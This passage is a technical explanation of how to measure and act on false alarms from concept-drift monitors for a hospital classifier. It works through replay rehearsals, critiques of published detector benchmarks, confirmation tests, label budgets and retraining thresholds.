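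A tolerance also makes a large batch less sensitive to dependence. If the accuracy has not changed, a million independent predictions give a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. Even if dependence multiplied the variance by 20.8, as Prati and de Faria found for recall on Elec2, the standard error would be 0.1 points, a tenth of the tolerance, and a false alarm would be extremely unlikely. Dependence matters more when the true deviation is exactly Δ. In that case, if autocorrelation triples the variance, the simple batch version rejects about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

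## Checking a monitor's false-alarm rate and acting on its alarms

Independence and a stable distribution are hard to verify, but before the monitor goes live, the hospital can measure its false-alarm rate directly by running it on past data in which nothing changed.

### A rehearsal on drift-free history

1. The hospital fixes every setting, including the reference sample, the batch size, the threshold and any correction for multiple tests.
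2. It collects a run of past nights on which, according to evidence other than the monitor, nothing changed. The laboratory used the same test, for example, and no care home started sending patients.
3. It replays these nights in their original order, with each laboratory result arriving two days late, as it would in use.
4. It counts the alarms and compares the count with the promised rate.

The hospital needs many nights of data for the count to be informative. If the promised rate is 5% and the true rate is 10%, a 30-night replay gives three alarms on average instead of 1.5. The hospital can reject the promised rate at level 0.05 only if it sees five or more alarms, which happens with probability 18%. With 170 nights, the cutoff is 14 alarms. The probability of reaching it is 4.7% if the true rate is 5%, and 81% if the true rate is 10%. Three or fewer alarms in 170 nights would have probability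 3% at a true rate of 5%, and would suggest that the threshold is stricter than intended and the monitor too slow to detect changes.

Checking a strict false-alarm level takes a much longer history, because the reliability of the check depends on the expected number of alarms. To tell one false alarm a year from two with the same reliability, the hospital would need about nine years of unchanged nights. It can instead draw thousands of artificial batches at random from the history. This checks the threshold and the software, but random draws remove the weekly cycles and the dependence between patients, so only replaying the history in time order tests their effects.

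The replay should use the same reference sample that the monitor will use later, because the false-alarm rate depends on chance errors in that sample. The hospital must not remove a night from the history because the monitor raised an alarm on it, because that would automatically lower the measured rate. If most alarms fall on Saturdays, the hospital should change the reference, not the threshold.

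A rehearsal can also set the threshold, but a separate replay is then needed to measure the resulting false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* does this with simulated streams, adjusting each detector until it raises no false alarms on unchanged streams and then evaluating it on different ones. DDM and its variant EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test, which accumulates evidence of a rise in the error rate, stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one of the benchmarks. A rehearsal should therefore include some replays with an artificial change, to measure how much power the test has left at the chosen threshold.

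### Five detectors on 30 unchanged days

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* reports a rehearsal of this kind on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, the monitor receives a random batch drawn from the same distribution as the fixed reference. The paper repeats the 30-day run with five random seeds for each of ten batch sizes from 50 to 500. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

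| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifier test, AUC of at least 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PSI figures agree with the theory for the smallest batches, where a fixed limit is too low for the noise in the histograms. For batches of 100, the chi-square approximation predicts about seven alarm days if the 14 features are independent, but the paper reports 29. Nearly empty bins are a likely cause of the extra alarms, because many of the features take few distinct values.

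The reported KS alarm counts are too low for the stated method. The paper describes its standard version as a KS test at level 0.05 on each feature. With 14 independent continuous features, such a monitor would raise an alarm on 51% of unchanged days. The KS test is conservative on features with many ties, which lowers this rate, but age and the sampling weight have many distinct values. Those two features alone should cause about 146 alarms in 1,500 days, but the paper reports only 11 over all batch sizes and seeds. If each test instead used the Bonferroni level of 0.05/14, the two features would cause about 11.

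The results labelled "standard" therefore look like corrected results, possibly because of the software. The paper lists Alibi Detect among its libraries. According to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*, the reference page for that library's KS detector, the detector uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 and applies a Bonferroni correction by default, so someone who sets only the threshold gets a corrected test. The paper does not specify which library ran its KS tests, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

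The default does not explain why the paper's corrected and uncorrected columns are identical for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. If the program had divided 0.05 by 14 and the library had divided it again, the second KS column would show at most about five alarms, not 11. The same results probably went into both columns. MMD and LSDD compare whole records and give one p-value a day, so they need no correction for the number of features. At level 0.05 each should raise about 75 alarms in 1,500 days, but the paper's counts are 9 for MMD and 17 for LSDD. With 100 permutations and a p-value that can be exactly zero, a test at the corrected level would raise about 15. The paper miscalculates that level, but this doesn't change the result because only a p-value of zero is below either the correct level or the mistaken one.

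A Bonferroni correction generally reduces false alarms greatly and lowers power, as the paper concludes, but the paper's tables do not support this. The two columns of false alarms are the same, and the table of detection rates has only "standard" rows. Those rates come from batches of 200 in which ages rose gradually over ten days. The KS monitor raised an alarm on 30% of those days when the total rise was 5 years and on 90% when it was 20 years. The figures for PSI were 40% and 84%, but at that batch size PSI also raised false alarms eight times as often as the KS tests, so the comparison favours PSI.

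The hospital can check its own software by generating 14 columns of independent random numbers from one distribution and testing a thousand unchanged batches. The software should raise about 510 alarms if it applies no correction and about 50 if it does. Seldon also offers a false discovery rate correction, which likewise gives about 50 alarms if all null hypotheses are true.

### What benchmarks measure

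Published comparisons of detectors often contain too few unchanged batches to estimate a false-alarm rate. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared detectors that use a classifier's errors with detectors that compare input distributions. On three synthetic data sources with abrupt drift, ADWIN found every change in the right batch and raised no false alarms. But each source had ten streams with only two batches before the change, so each zero comes from 20 unchanged batches and is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

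The airline-flight stream had two unchanged batches, a Wednesday and a Thursday, so the measured false-alarm rate could only be 0, 50% or 100%. Most detectors raised false alarms on both days. ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier did best, with one false alarm in the two days, and it found the change on Friday. In the synthetic streams, when one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms but found the changes much later, and one detector flagged every batch.

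*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* compares ten detectors on 16 datasets and distinguishes false alarms from repeated alarms, which follow a correct alarm within a set window. Its false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-repeated alarms. This is close to a false discovery rate and does not measure the chance of an alarm on an unchanged batch.

The paper also shows that a detector's results can depend heavily on the classifier. On one stream with gradual drift, DDM's false alarms were on average 238,456 observations apart with a naive Bayes classifier, but only 1,408 apart with a decision tree that learns from the stream. Among three detectors, DDM had the best overall score with naive Bayes and the worst with the decision tree. A benchmark can help narrow the choice of detectors, but the hospital still has to try the chosen one with its own classifier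 and data.

### Responses to an alarm

An alarm means only that the data are unlikely under the null hypothesis. The hospital still has to find the cause, because different causes can require very different responses.

| What the hospital finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A known harmless cause, such as a Saturday | Ignore the alarm and compare Saturdays with Saturdays |
| A fault in the data, such as a miscalibrated thermometer | Repair the fault and keep the readings out of any training data |
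| A change that the hospital made itself, such as a new version of the classifier | Roll back to the previous version |
| New inputs, but an error rate within the tolerance | Keep the classifier and consider a new reference sample |
| An error rate above the tolerance, because the relation between records and influenza has changed | Retrain and compare the new classifier with the old one |
| Nothing, and later batches look normal | Record a probable false alarm |

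Finding where the change occurred often reveals its cause. The hospital can repeat the test for each feature, department and age group, correcting for the number of tests. To get valid p-values, it should run these tests on the next night's batch. The batch that raised the alarm was unusual, so some feature in it is likely to look changed even if the alarm was false.

Localising drift detection can also reduce retraining. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs into clusters, run ADWIN on the model's errors in each, and retrain only where it raises an alarm (*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*). This reduced retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy, although retraining everything on a sliding window often gave the best predictions. The simulated changes followed clusters in the data, the situation the method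 is designed for. The reduction would probably be smaller for a change that cuts across clusters, such as a new laboratory test.

### A second test before acting

A monitor can confirm an alarm automatically with a second test. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (Yu, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) uses Linear Four Rates to find suspected changes. When Linear Four Rates raises an alarm, a permutation test like that of Harel and colleagues compares the labelled data before and after the suspected time. The monitor reports drift only if both tests reject.

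Let α₁ and α₂ be the false-alarm rates of the screening test and the confirming test, and β₁ and β₂ their probabilities of missing a given change. If the two tests are independent, the combined rates are

false alarm: α₁ · α₂

missed change: β₁ + (1 − β₁) · β₂.

In the earlier example, one night in a hundred followed a real change, and the nightly test at level 0.05 gave about five false alarms and 0.6 true ones per hundred nights. Following each alarm with an independent confirming test at level 0.05 with 80% power would leave about 0.25 false alarms and 0.46 true ones. About two thirds of the confirmed alarms would then be real, up from one in ten, but the combined power would be 46%, down from 57% for the nightly test alone.

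Independence is a strong assumption when both tests use the same data. A batch that is unusual by chance will tend to set off both tests. In the extreme case, running the same test twice on the same batch leaves the false-alarm rate at 5% instead of 0.25%. However dependent the tests are, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the smaller of α₁ and α₂, provided that α₂ is the rate on all unchanged batches, not only on those the screening test selects.

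Repeating the same test on fresh data makes the results nearly independent, but it gains little over a single stricter test. Suppose the hospital acts only after alarms on two consecutive nights, each at level 0.05. If the nights are independent, this gives one false alarm in 420 nights on average. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 36%, the rule takes about five nights to respond, and so does a single nightly test with the same false-alarm rate. Confirmation is most useful when the second test has better information than the first, such as labels.

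### Paying for labels only when they are needed

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposes two monitors that request labels only after detecting a possible change. The more successful one tracks the distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and a fully confident prediction of the same class. If the classifier gives a patient a 0.7 probability of influenza, that distance is 0.42. When the average distance rises significantly, the monitor requests labels for data from before and after the suspected change and runs a permutation test on the classifier's losses.

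On seven of eight synthetic datasets with four abrupt changes each, this monitor requested 13% to 35% of the labels and detected changes about as well as DDM, which needs all of them. The other monitor, which screens each feature with a KS test, requested 34% to 98% of the labels on those seven. On the eighth dataset, the labels changed while the input distribution stayed the same. The screening tests couldn't detect this, so neither monitor requested labels for a confirming test or found any of the changes. DDM found nearly all of them.

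The screening level determines how much the hospital would spend on labels. If it had to pay for them, screening at level 0.05 would mean buying labels on about 18 unchanged nights a year, for 5,400 of 109,500 patients. Screening at level 0.20 would cost four times as much but raise the screening power from 57% to 80%. The hospital can use the looser level because the confirming test limits false alarms. It can choose α₁ based on its budget for labels and α₂ based on the number of false alarms it will accept.

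*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called CDSeer that regularly requests a few labels, so it can detect drift even when the inputs don't change. It groups the latest 1,000 observations into clusters, asks an expert to label one from each cluster, and spreads those labels to similar observations. It then trains a second model on the result and raises an alarm when the two models disagree more often than before. CDSeer used labels for 0.6% to 0.8% of the observations. On three datasets with known changes in P(Y | X) and no change in the inputs, it found 80% to 100% of the changes, but only 48% to 71% of its alarms were correct. CDSeer can flag possible changes using few labels, but a larger labelled sample should then confirm them.

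### When retraining helps

Retraining a model when a detector raises an alarm can greatly improve its accuracy. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy on an electricity dataset was 66.1% without retraining and 77.3% with retraining after CDSeer's alarms. On a network congestion dataset, accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 96.8%. Congestion made up less than 4.1% of that dataset, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model predicts congestion.

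Retraining after an alarm can also make a model worse. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* simulated 500 streams of 1,000 observations from each of four generators, with one abrupt change in the middle. Its models learned from every observation, and an alarm reset them completely. Resetting clearly helped when the change was severe, such as when the labels flipped. When a parameter shifted only slightly, models that were reset after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning without a reset, and even a perfectly timed reset did only about as well as none.

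More false alarms went with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in two. Part of this correlation may arise because the detectors monitor the model's errors, so a model that makes more mistakes can trigger more alarms. The experiment also tests a drastic response to an alarm. A hospital that retrains on old and new data together would lose less after a false alarm but adapt more slowly after a severe change.

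A new model trained only on data from after the change matches current conditions but has few examples to learn from. The hospital, for instance, collects 600 labelled patients in two nights. For such cases, Yu, Abraham and colleagues fit the new classifier with a penalty on its distance from the old one, so it stays close to the old classifier where the new data leave the answer uncertain. This should work well when the laboratory switches to a slightly more sensitive test, but poorly if the rule has reversed.

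### Letting accuracy set the threshold

If an alarm only triggers retraining, the best threshold is the one that gives the most accurate model. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that perfect detection doesn't always maximize accuracy, and that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. They also prove that the best sequence of changing thresholds is at least as good as the best fixed one. This last result follows from the fact that a fixed threshold is a special case of such a sequence, and it doesn't show that an algorithm can find the best sequence in advance.

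Their algorithm adjusts the threshold after each alarm by running three models side by side for a few batches:

- The early model adapts to the batch before the alarm. If it is the most accurate, the alarm came too late, and the algorithm lowers the threshold to the previous batch's statistic.
- The reactive model adapts to the batch that caused the alarm. If it wins, the threshold stays the same.
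- The previous model does not adapt. If it wins, the algorithm treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold to just above the statistic that caused it.

The winner then becomes the model in use. On the airline data, this reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised a simple classifier's average accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Accuracy also improved in most other pairings of detectors and datasets. It fell in some, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a model doing well by chance during the short comparison.

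The comparison is noisy for the hospital too. If two models disagree on 10% of patients, the difference between their accuracies over three nights (900 patients) has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gain of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

The algorithm maximizes the share of correct predictions and does not control the false-alarm rate. Its threshold can fall as well as rise, so an initial level of 0.05 means nothing after a few adjustments. The hospital therefore needs to separate the decision to alert staff from the decision to replace the classifier. It can use a test with a fixed level for alerts and a comparison of models on new patients for replacement. Keeping the old classifier running during that comparison also makes it easy to roll back.

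After a replacement, the monitor usually needs a new reference sample, and a sample collected too quickly weakens the test. If the hospital used 300 patients from a single night instead of 3,000, the nightly test's power to detect a rise from 30% to 36% in the share of patients over 65 would fall from 57% to about 35%. The new reference also changes the false-alarm rate, so the hospital has to rehearse the monitor again once it has enough unchanged nights.
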